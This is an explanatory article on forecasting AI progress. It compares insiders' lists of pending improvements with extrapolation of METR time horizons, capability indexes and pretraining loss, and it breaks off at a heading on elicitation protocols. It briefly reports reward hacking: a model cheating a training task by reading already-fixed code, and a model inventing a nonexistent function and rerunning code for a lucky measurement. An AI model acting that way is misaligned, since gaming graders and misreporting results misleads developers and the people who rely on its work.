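# Forecasting AI progress from insiders' lists of pending improvements and from trend extrapolation

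## Two ways to forecast the next year of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress estimate how capable the best AI systems will be at a future date. Companies use them to plan products, and governments and safety researchers use them to judge which precautions need to be ready, and when. Two methods are common for forecasts of roughly three months to two years ahead. A forecaster can ask the people who build the systems which problems they expect to fix soon, and add up the gains. Or the forecaster can measure how fast systems have improved and assume that the pace will continue.

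In 2025 the two methods led to different forecasts. AI companies had begun to train their models on large numbers of practice tasks that software could grade automatically, and many of the tasks were bad. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, argued that the tasks were also far too few and too narrow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work. To use as much computing power on such tasks as they already used on the earlier stages of training, companies would need about 10,000 years' worth of them. Once companies had tasks on that scale, the three expected a jump like the one that came with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do many things that nobody had specifically trained it to do. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so they knew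 the problem well but also had a commercial interest in the argument.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, took the other side in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). It had been hearing that companies had so far trained on poor tasks and that performance would leap once they had decent ones. Redwood agreed that the tasks would get better and that this would matter a good deal, but it expected progress to continue at about the usual rate, arguing that better tasks had been driving that rate all along. The two sides largely agreed on the problem and its solution, but disagreed about how much the expected improvement in tasks should raise a forecast.

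### How models improve

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then apply reinforcement learning (the "RL" in both titles), in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely.

The practice tasks take place in reinforcement learning environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around the industry for the research group Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions the model can take plus the surroundings that determine their effects. One example is a software project with a bug, where the grader runs the project's tests. Another is an imitation holiday-rental website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city. Companies often build and sell the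 setting, the task and the grader together, and people often call the whole package an "environment".

An environment can be bad in several ways. The model may find a way to cheat, such as reading a later version of the code in which the bug is already fixed. The imitation website may be full of bugs. Or the task may be so hard that every attempt fails, or so easy that every attempt succeeds, and in either case the model learns nothing. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, according to Barber and Denain, while Mechanize puts the computing cost of training on one at about $2,400, so a bad task can waste more money on computing than it cost to make. Barber and Denain also cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. The people who expected a jump were therefore right that bad environments were a problem and that money was going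 into fixing it.

Developers can also improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a series of steps to follow. As of May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) rated the gains from scaffolding in general software engineering as extremely small.

To compare improvements as different as these, researchers often convert them into effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Effective compute is that amount multiplied by how much better algorithms have made each unit of it:

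effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Redwood Research guessed that training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year and that algorithmic efficiency was growing about 4.5-fold, which together would increase effective compute roughly 16-fold a year. At that rate, a fix that quadruples effective compute equals half a year of progress, since two fourfold gains make sixteen. The 4.5 is an eyeballed number, as its source admits. A single multiplier also hides differences between improvements. Some help more the larger the training run, and some have greatly improved competition maths and programming without transferring well to other work.

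### How people measure it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare one model with another. Epoch AI estimates that the best models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's scale within one to three years, after which the scores no longer tell them apart. Tracking progress for longer requires a measure that stays useful longer than individual benchmarks do, and two such measures come up often.

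A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation group METR estimates time horizons from results on over a hundred software tasks and publishes them in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A capabilities index is a single score for a model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks and gives more credit for doing well on harder ones.

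### A catalogue and a trend

A catalogue is a list of specific improvements that people close to the work expect to make soon. Each entry has a problem, a fix and an expected gain. Insiders, meaning people who work at a company building leading models or have seen its unpublished data, can write the best entries. Arguments made in 2025 are enough to fill a short catalogue. The first row comes from Barnett and colleagues. The other two are improvements that Redwood Research had heard others hoped for, with Redwood's own sceptical estimates of their value.

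| Problem | Expected fix | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Models train on too few and too narrow environments | Thousands of varied environments, many of which ask the model to replicate existing software | A jump like GPT-3's, with no figure attached |
| Companies botch their largest training runs | Teams learn to run training properly at the new scale | At most about fourfold in effective compute, or half a year of progress |
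| Software is poor at checking answers such as proofs written in ordinary language | A new checking method, which OpenAI was rumoured to have used in reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Less than a quarter of a year of progress in software engineering |

The second and third rows add up to less than nine months of ordinary progress. The first row cannot be added to them because "a GPT-3 moment" is not a quantity, and a year later two reasonable people could look at the same models and disagree about whether it had happened.

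Trend extrapolation means fitting a trend to past values of a capability measure and extending it. If the measure has doubled every six months, the forecast for a year from now is four times today's value. Redwood Research did this with time horizons. A naive extension of the 2025 trend led in three years to models that could complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. The calculation uses no information about particular fixes, so a forecaster could do it without knowing what a reinforcement learning environment is.

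A catalogue is easy to confuse with a list of things AI still cannot do, which people usually draw up to argue that progress will be slow. The same weakness can appear on both. It belongs in the catalogue if somebody has a remedy in hand and expects it to work by some date, but the argument for slow progress assumes that no remedy is coming soon. Barnett and colleagues make both kinds of claim within a few paragraphs. They expect more environments to yield models that can finish complex software projects from a precise specification, and they doubt that the same models will be any good at high-level management or at planning outside narrow software domains. The first claim is a reason to forecast more progress in the coming year, while the second limits how much to expect. A forecaster who collects weaknesses of current models without asking which have a fix under way won't be able to tell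 whether the list supports a higher or lower forecast.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a very similar choice in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They divided a forecaster's information into singular information, which is about the case at hand, and distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. A publisher guessing the sales of a new novel has singular information about its author, style and plot, and may also have distributional information about how novels generally sell. People rely on singular information even when it is scant and unreliable, and they neglect distributional information.

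In planning, that neglect leads to what Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long a project will take, even when their own past projects ran late and even when they are penalised for underestimating. Part of the reason is that many different things can delay a project. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, the weather stays good, and so on. If ten independent hazards each have a 5% chance of occurring, there is a 40% chance that at least one will occur (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and few people would guess a number that high.

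*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the names these two approaches still have, the inside view and the outside view. An inside-view forecast is based on the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events. An outside-view forecast is based on how similar cases have gone.

Kahneman describes the standard illustration, from his own experience, in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how much longer a finished draft would take. The answers ran from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that he could think of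 none that had finished in less than seven years, and that the present team was slightly below average. Yet his own estimate, written a few minutes earlier, had been in line with everyone else's. The team carried on, the book took eight years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer a fluke and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view. He argues only that a decent comparison class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster should start there and then adjust for what is special about the case.

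In AI forecasting, the catalogue corresponds only loosely to the inside view, and the trend to the outside view. A catalogue consists of details and plans supplied by people deep in the work, while a trend ignores what the engineers are doing this month.

The textbook team was extrapolating too. It took the time it had spent on its first couple of chapters and projected that pace over the rest. "Extrapolating was a mistake," Kahneman writes, because the early chapters were the easier ones and the team's commitment was probably at its peak. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, counts the extension of current trends as part of the inside view, and so does a 2002 review by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that the economist Robin Hanson quoted in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). Usage has since drifted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* found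 people calling trend extrapolation an outside view, but also calling it an inside view when it came with an argument for why that trend was the right one to extend. It advised dropping both terms and naming the actual method. A strict outside view of an AI trend would require collecting comparable trends, from AI or other technologies, and counting how many of them held for another year or two.

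Extrapolating a trend also takes judgement, because somebody has to pick the measure, the first data point and the shape of the curve. Kahneman and Tversky made a similar point in 1977 about forecasts from mathematical models, which depend on intuition in the choice of variables. Choosing a comparison class takes judgement too. In the exchange that followed Hanson's post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that no past situation resembled the arrival of AI closely enough to support an outside view, and that a person who already has an answer in mind will choose a class that supports it. Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. Yudkowsky later called this sort of argument "reference class tennis", in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. His objection is weaker against a one-year forecast of a time horizon, which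 has already been measured for years, than against a forecast of when AI will arrive, which the two were debating.

A forecaster can also take an outside view of the catalogue. Flyvbjerg describes three steps: find a class of similar past projects, work out how their outcomes were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. A forecaster could do this with old catalogues by checking how many of the listed fixes arrived on time and what fraction of the promised gain they delivered. Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing development projects in different fields by percentage overrun, which is easier than comparing them by cost. Similarly, two catalogues with nothing in common can be compared by the ratio of actual to predicted gain.

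A forecast based on a catalogue of AI improvements can be too high or too low, whereas every surprise that befell Kahneman's textbook team delayed the book. The forecast can be too high because a fix arrives late or yields less than its inventor hoped. Some entries may also have been hype from the start. Flyvbjerg separates honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, where planners skew a forecast to win approval, and Redwood Research discounted the rumours about OpenAI's checking method because the company had strong reasons to hype it. But the forecast can just as well be too low, because engineers also make improvements that were on nobody's list.

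The limits of three months and two years are practical. Over a shorter period, the chance timing of a company's next model release can outweigh everything else. Over a longer one, insiders do not yet know what they will be fixing, and the inputs behind the trend may change. Redwood Research, for example, expected growth in training compute to slow by around 2029 because of a shortage of investment or chip factories. Between those limits, a forecaster who has both an insiders' list and a trend line needs to know which method predicts better. The forecaster also needs a way to tell, since a forecast as vague as a "GPT-3 moment" can never clearly fail, and a way to use both methods when they disagree, as they did in 2025.

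## How to extrapolate a capability trend

Trend extrapolation is the simpler method, and the arithmetic is short. The hard parts are choosing the measure, the curve and the starting date, and estimating how wrong the forecast could be. The choice of starting date alone can change a one-year forecast by a factor of more than four.

### Measuring with time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) bases METR's time horizon on how long software tasks take people. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them. The tasks range from picking out the shell script among four file names (3 seconds), through fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), to making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours). A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If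 METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

Each model then tries each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model it fits a curve that links the chance of success to the length of the task:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and the fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's passes and fails. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, a model with h = 8 hours and β = 1 would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

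In the data of Kwa and colleagues, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 and 207 days respectively. A forecaster who cares about reliability should therefore expect much shorter horizons that grow at a similar rate.

An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on METR's own code, contractors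 took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than its maintainers. By that ratio, a task that takes a contractor eight hours could take somebody who knows the code half an hour to an hour and a half.

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic grading. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and reports similar exponential trends there, though the horizons themselves differ widely. Progress may also be faster or slower on messy real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure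 and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. A forecast of METR's measure therefore applies to tasks like METR's, and extending it to jobs requires a separate argument.

Time-horizon measurements also become less reliable as models approach the length of the longest tasks in the collection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the collection, raising the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

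Near the ceiling, the estimate depends heavily on statistical choices. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. It fell despite the better results because, without a few failures on trivial tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

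Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Harder tasks extend the range of capability that can be measured, but human times and clear pass marks are hardest to get for those tasks.

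Even well below the ceiling, one doubling of the time horizon may not represent as much progress as another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

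### Measuring with a capabilities index

A capabilities index covers more ground. The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on item response theory, which testing bodies use to compare students who sat different exams. In its usual form, the theory gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score of m on b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

A computer searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the known scores. Nobody has to run every model on every benchmark. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results allow a comparison between A and C. The same overlap lets the index continue once the best models score close to the maximum on an old benchmark, provided somebody has made a harder one and run enough of the same models on both.

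The units of a capability index have no natural meaning. Epoch AI first described the best models as gaining about 0.6 units a year, equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but its published index uses a different scale, on which Gemini 3 Pro scores 154. A reader cannot tell from a ten-point gain what new things a model can do. Scores from two indexes built the same way may not be comparable either. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method using hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, these overlap too little with public data for Anthropic's scores to be compared with Epoch's.

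A high index score also doesn't show how useful a model is at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

### Measuring with pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can be measured without tasks. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, so better prediction means lower loss. Perplexity is the logarithm's base raised to the power of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations.

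*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a model's error in predicting unseen text, called its loss, as a shared measure for AI developers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on company code kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76.

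Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists OpenAI models with their losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

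| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third on the index. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points.

Capabilities can improve substantially even when loss barely changes. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight reasoning models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts whether the figure carries over to the leading companies' closed models, but OpenAI's models also improved with little change in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of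 Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite coming out almost three years apart. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, or about six doublings, nearly all of which a forecast based only on loss would have missed.

Comparing loss between companies fails too, because each measures it on its own code. Only the slopes are comparable, and a company can shift its own numbers by changing the training mix or the format of the test. A forecast of loss also doesn't specify which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

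The time horizon is the most convenient of the three measures for a forecast of about a year that someone will later compare with a catalogue of pending improvements. It has a concrete meaning and a natural unit, the doubling, and it reflects gains from every stage of training. A forecaster who uses it should also check the capabilities index for signs that progress on software tasks has outpaced progress on other tasks.

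### Fitting the line

A straight line is only useful on a scale where progress could plausibly stay linear, and a percentage is not such a scale because it cannot exceed 100%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the newsletter Understanding AI gives the best scores as 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. A line through the 2020 and 2023 scores rises by about 14 points a year, reaching 101% in 2024 and 115% in 2025.

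The usual remedy is to transform each score before drawing the line. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, and around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score cannot get much above 93%. A suitable transformation is the logarithm of the distance above the floor divided by the distance below the ceiling:

x = ln((score − 25) / (93 − score))

The new scale has no upper limit. GPT-3 scores −0.95 on it and GPT-4 scores 2.23. A line through those two values, converted back to percentages, gives 90.6% for 2024 and 92.1% for 2025, each about two points too high. That is a respectable forecast, but a nearly saturated benchmark is a poor basis for forecasting, because within a few points of the ceiling, a small error in the assumed ceiling or a few lucky answers changes x a lot.

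METR's curve and the item response formula build a transformation of this kind into the measure itself, so a forecaster can fit a line to the index directly. A time horizon needs one more step, because it grows by multiplication. Epoch AI takes its logarithm, which makes the progress roughly linear. With logarithms to base 2, the equation is

log₂ h(t) = a + t/d

where h is the time horizon, t is the time from now in months, a is the logarithm of the horizon today, and d is the doubling time. Every d months the right-hand side grows by one, which means that h doubles. METR considered other shapes and found that an exponential fits the record from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would shoot up to infinity at a finite date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown the data cannot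 locate the top of the S.

Suppose that the best model today has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, so a = 3. With a doubling time of 4 months, the horizon doubles three times in a year, and the forecast for a year from now is 8 × 2³ = 64 hours. With a doubling time of 7 months, it doubles 12/7 ≈ 1.7 times, and the forecast is about 26 hours. METR's January 2026 task collection could not have reliably confirmed either number, so testing even this small forecast depends on somebody building longer tasks in time.

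Kwa and colleagues estimated a and d from real data with an ordinary linear regression of log horizon on each model's public announcement date. They used only models that were at the frontier when they came out, so the result is a forecast of the best released model and does not cover models that companies hold internally. The latest model may not lie on the line. If the line passes through 6 hours today but the best model's measured horizon is 8 hours, a forecast that starts from the line will be a quarter lower at every future date than one that starts from the model.

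The slope is more trustworthy than the level. If METR's timings made every task look twice as long as it should, all horizons would double, which would add 1 to a and leave d unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertain human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the post acknowledges that if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the error would differ between short and long tasks and would change the slope too.

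### Choosing the window

The forecaster has to choose how far back to start the trend, because a regression can't determine that. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for three starting years, on both the older and the newer set of tasks. The right-hand column converts the doubling times on the newer tasks into annual growth.

| Data from | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth in a year |
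|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (older estimates before 2023) | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

At these rates, the invented model's 8-hour horizon would grow to between 29 and 137 hours in a year. The rate depends on the set of tasks as well as the starting year. Switching to the newer tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent part of the trend line steeper.

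A long window has more data and averages out lucky and unlucky releases, but it may include a period when progress worked differently. A short window reflects current conditions, but it contains few models, so each one strongly affects the estimated trend. METR had estimates on the newer tasks for only 11 models that were state of the art when released. Estimates for a single year are even less reliable. For 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 143 days, while ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days.

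A good reason to start a trend line late is a known change in how companies build models, ideally one that shows up in more than one measure. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. It notes that both dates roughly match the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. This is decent support for starting the trend line in 2024.

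The trend in pretraining loss bends at a different date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. A single line fitted to the whole record would badly underestimate the current rate, but a line fitted only to the steep part would rely on less than a year of data from a small test set. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, which is another argument for fitting only recent data.

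Nguyen and Fithian's findings complicate the choice. Between 2023 and early 2025, the best horizon on METR's newer tasks rose from 3.5 minutes to an hour, and most of that rise was in a range of task lengths where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Part of the speed since 2023 may therefore come from measuring progress by task length. If so, a trend fitted to those years would overstate future progress.

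Forecasters do well to choose which period of data to fit before seeing the forecast it produces, and to try at least one other period. Cotra faced this choice in January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, while a four-month doubling time gave about 40. Cotra was unsure whether the faster trend was real and chose a median of 24 hours, close to the long-run figure, but within two months thought it much too low.

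### Working out the error band

The regression's confidence interval is too narrow to use as the forecast's error band. For data since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year. METR obtained this interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the models' attempts at them, so it reflects how much the past trend might have differed with other tasks, but not the possibility that progress next year will be faster or slower than in the past.

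J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond offered a better starting point in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), a study of falling costs in technologies such as solar panels. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each period by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a year of unusually slow progress does not make a faster year more likely afterwards, as it would if progress always returned to a fixed line.

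For AI, let y be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon and σ the standard deviation of the shocks (this σ has nothing to do with the curve above). The forecaster estimates the drift as the average gain over the last m periods and projects it τ periods ahead from the latest value. Two errors result. The τ future shocks add up to a variance of τσ². The estimated drift is also off, because it contains the average of m past shocks, with a variance of σ²/m. The forecast uses that drift τ times over, and multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ². The total is

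error variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Models come out irregularly, so a practical way to use the formula is to record the best horizon at the end of each quarter. Suppose that over the last two years the invented horizon gained 0.3, 1.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.4, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5 doublings per quarter. That makes 6 doublings in 24 months, or one every 4 months, and σ is about 0.41. With m = 8, the errors are:

| Forecast | From future shocks (τ) | From the uncertain drift (τ²/m) | Standard deviation |
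|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months ahead | 1 | 0.125 | 0.43 doublings |
| 1 year ahead | 4 | 2 | 1.0 doubling |
| 2 years ahead | 8 | 8 | 1.6 doublings |

The one-year forecast is therefore 3 doublings, give or take 1. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the horizon has about a two-thirds chance of landing between 32 and 128 hours and an 80% chance of landing between 26 and 156. Because these ranges are symmetrical in doublings, they extend more hours above the central forecast than below it. The lower end of the 80% range matches the forecast from the 7-month doubling time, so a result in line with the long-run trend would not be very surprising to someone who had forecast from the recent one.

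Tripling the record to 24 quarters, with the same σ, would reduce the one-year standard deviation only from 1.0 to about 0.9, because most of the error comes from future shocks. At two years, uncertainty about the drift accounts for half of the variance, so a longer record helps more, if the older data still apply.

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 had a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. A normal curve with those percentiles has a standard deviation of about 0.85 doublings, slightly smaller than the invented one.

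The formula assumes that the drift is constant and that today's horizon is known exactly, and neither assumption is safe. A forecaster who thinks the 7-month rate still has a fair chance of being right should widen the band downwards, and one who expects AI to speed up its own development should widen it upwards. Today's horizon is also uncertain, since Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours already spans more than three and a half doublings. Some of that uncertainty cancels out if the later measurement uses the same tasks, because tasks that overstate today's model's horizon will probably overstate next year's too. If the tester changes the tasks in between, all of the uncertainty remains. METR's January update raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, or about 0.6 doublings, without any change to the model, so a forecast should name the version of the task collection as well as the number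 of hours.

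## How to collect a list of pending improvements from insiders

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend from published data, but to list pending improvements they need insiders' knowledge, which insiders seldom offer in a form that fits into a forecast. In a typical example, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher and newsletter writer Nathan Lambert describes the reinforcement learning environments on sale to AI companies as remarkably poor. He adds that countless researchers agree, and calls the faults "clearly fixable". His remark includes no estimate of how much fixing them would help or when it will happen.

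### What an entry should contain

A usable entry has seven parts: the problem, the fix, the measure the fix should improve, the expected gain on that measure, the date, the probability that the fix will have worked by then, and any other entries it overlaps with.

The problem and the fix need enough detail for two people to agree later on whether the fix happened. "Remove every coding task that the model can pass without repairing the bug" is specific enough, but "better environments" is too vague. Asking what has changed recently also helps, because a problem can stay on a company's list for a long time. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which sets out the model's abilities and risks, describes the model inventing a function that didn't exist and rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Several full-time staff had been working on faults of this kind for months,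 and Anthropic did not expect more feedback or better prompting to fix them.

The measure matters because a real improvement may not affect what is being forecast. For example, Lambert estimates that companies have often cut the cost of running a model by 10–30% after announcing its price, but making a model cheaper to run does not lengthen its time horizon.

The insider should give the expected gain as the gain if the fix works, and state the chance of failure separately. Otherwise "half a doubling" could mean a certain gain of that size or an even chance of a full doubling. The insider should also estimate the gain by comparing the next model with and without the fix. Comparing next year's model with this year's would credit the fix with gains from everyone else's work, and a forecaster who added up several such estimates would count the same progress several times.

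The date listed for each fix should be when a released model will include it, since the trend forecast is for released models. A fix that works in an experiment in March may not reach customers until September.

Suppose the company behind the invented 8-hour model has four improvements pending. The table gives gains in doublings of the 50% time horizon on one named version of the test tasks, and all its figures are invented.

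| Entry | Problem | Fix | Gain if it works (80% range) | Released within | Probability | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many training tasks have faulty graders | Audit and repair them | 1.0 (0.4–1.8) | 4 months | 80% | B |
| B | Few training tasks last longer than a day | Build several thousand that do | 1.5 (0.5–3.0) | 8 months | 60% | A, C |
| C | The model loses track of its plan during long jobs | Add a memory tool to the scaffolding | 0.5 (0.1–1.0) | 3 months | 70% | B |
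| D | Errors spoiled part of the last pretraining run | Correct them in the next run | 1.0 (0.3–1.6) | 9 months | 50% | None |

A and B both give the model more valid tasks to train on, so whichever arrives second will probably add less than it would have alone. B and C overlap because practice on long tasks may teach the model to keep track of its plan without a special tool.

### Whom to ask, and how

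The engineer working on a fix knows the most about whether it will work, but also has the largest stake in it. Someone who runs the company's evaluations will have seen how earlier fixes affected the scores. A good panel includes both, along with people from neighbouring teams who have no stake in the fix.

Anthropic faced a similar choice when it surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, as Anthropic noted in the model's system card, but people who have barely used a model can't judge it well. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, but this one included people in general research and in infrastructure and maintenance. Their estimates of their productivity gain from the model were more modest, with a median of 100%.

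METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools between February and April. It recommends that AI companies put such questions to managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to decisions about whether the tools are worth their cost and may be less biased than the people who use them.

Insiders should answer privately before any discussion, because a senior researcher's estimate tends to influence everyone else's. Private answers can still share the same mistake, as they did on Kahneman's textbook team, so a forecaster can also ask the kind of question Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert: of the last ten fixes your team expected to ship within six months, how many shipped, and how large were the gains?

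Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made people's work: how many months last month's work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and two of the questions gave clearly different results even though METR had designed them to be equivalent. When METR asked about speed instead of value, the median was 3 times. METR suspects this is because people use AI for extra tasks, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data, that would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much.

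### The IDEA protocol, step by step

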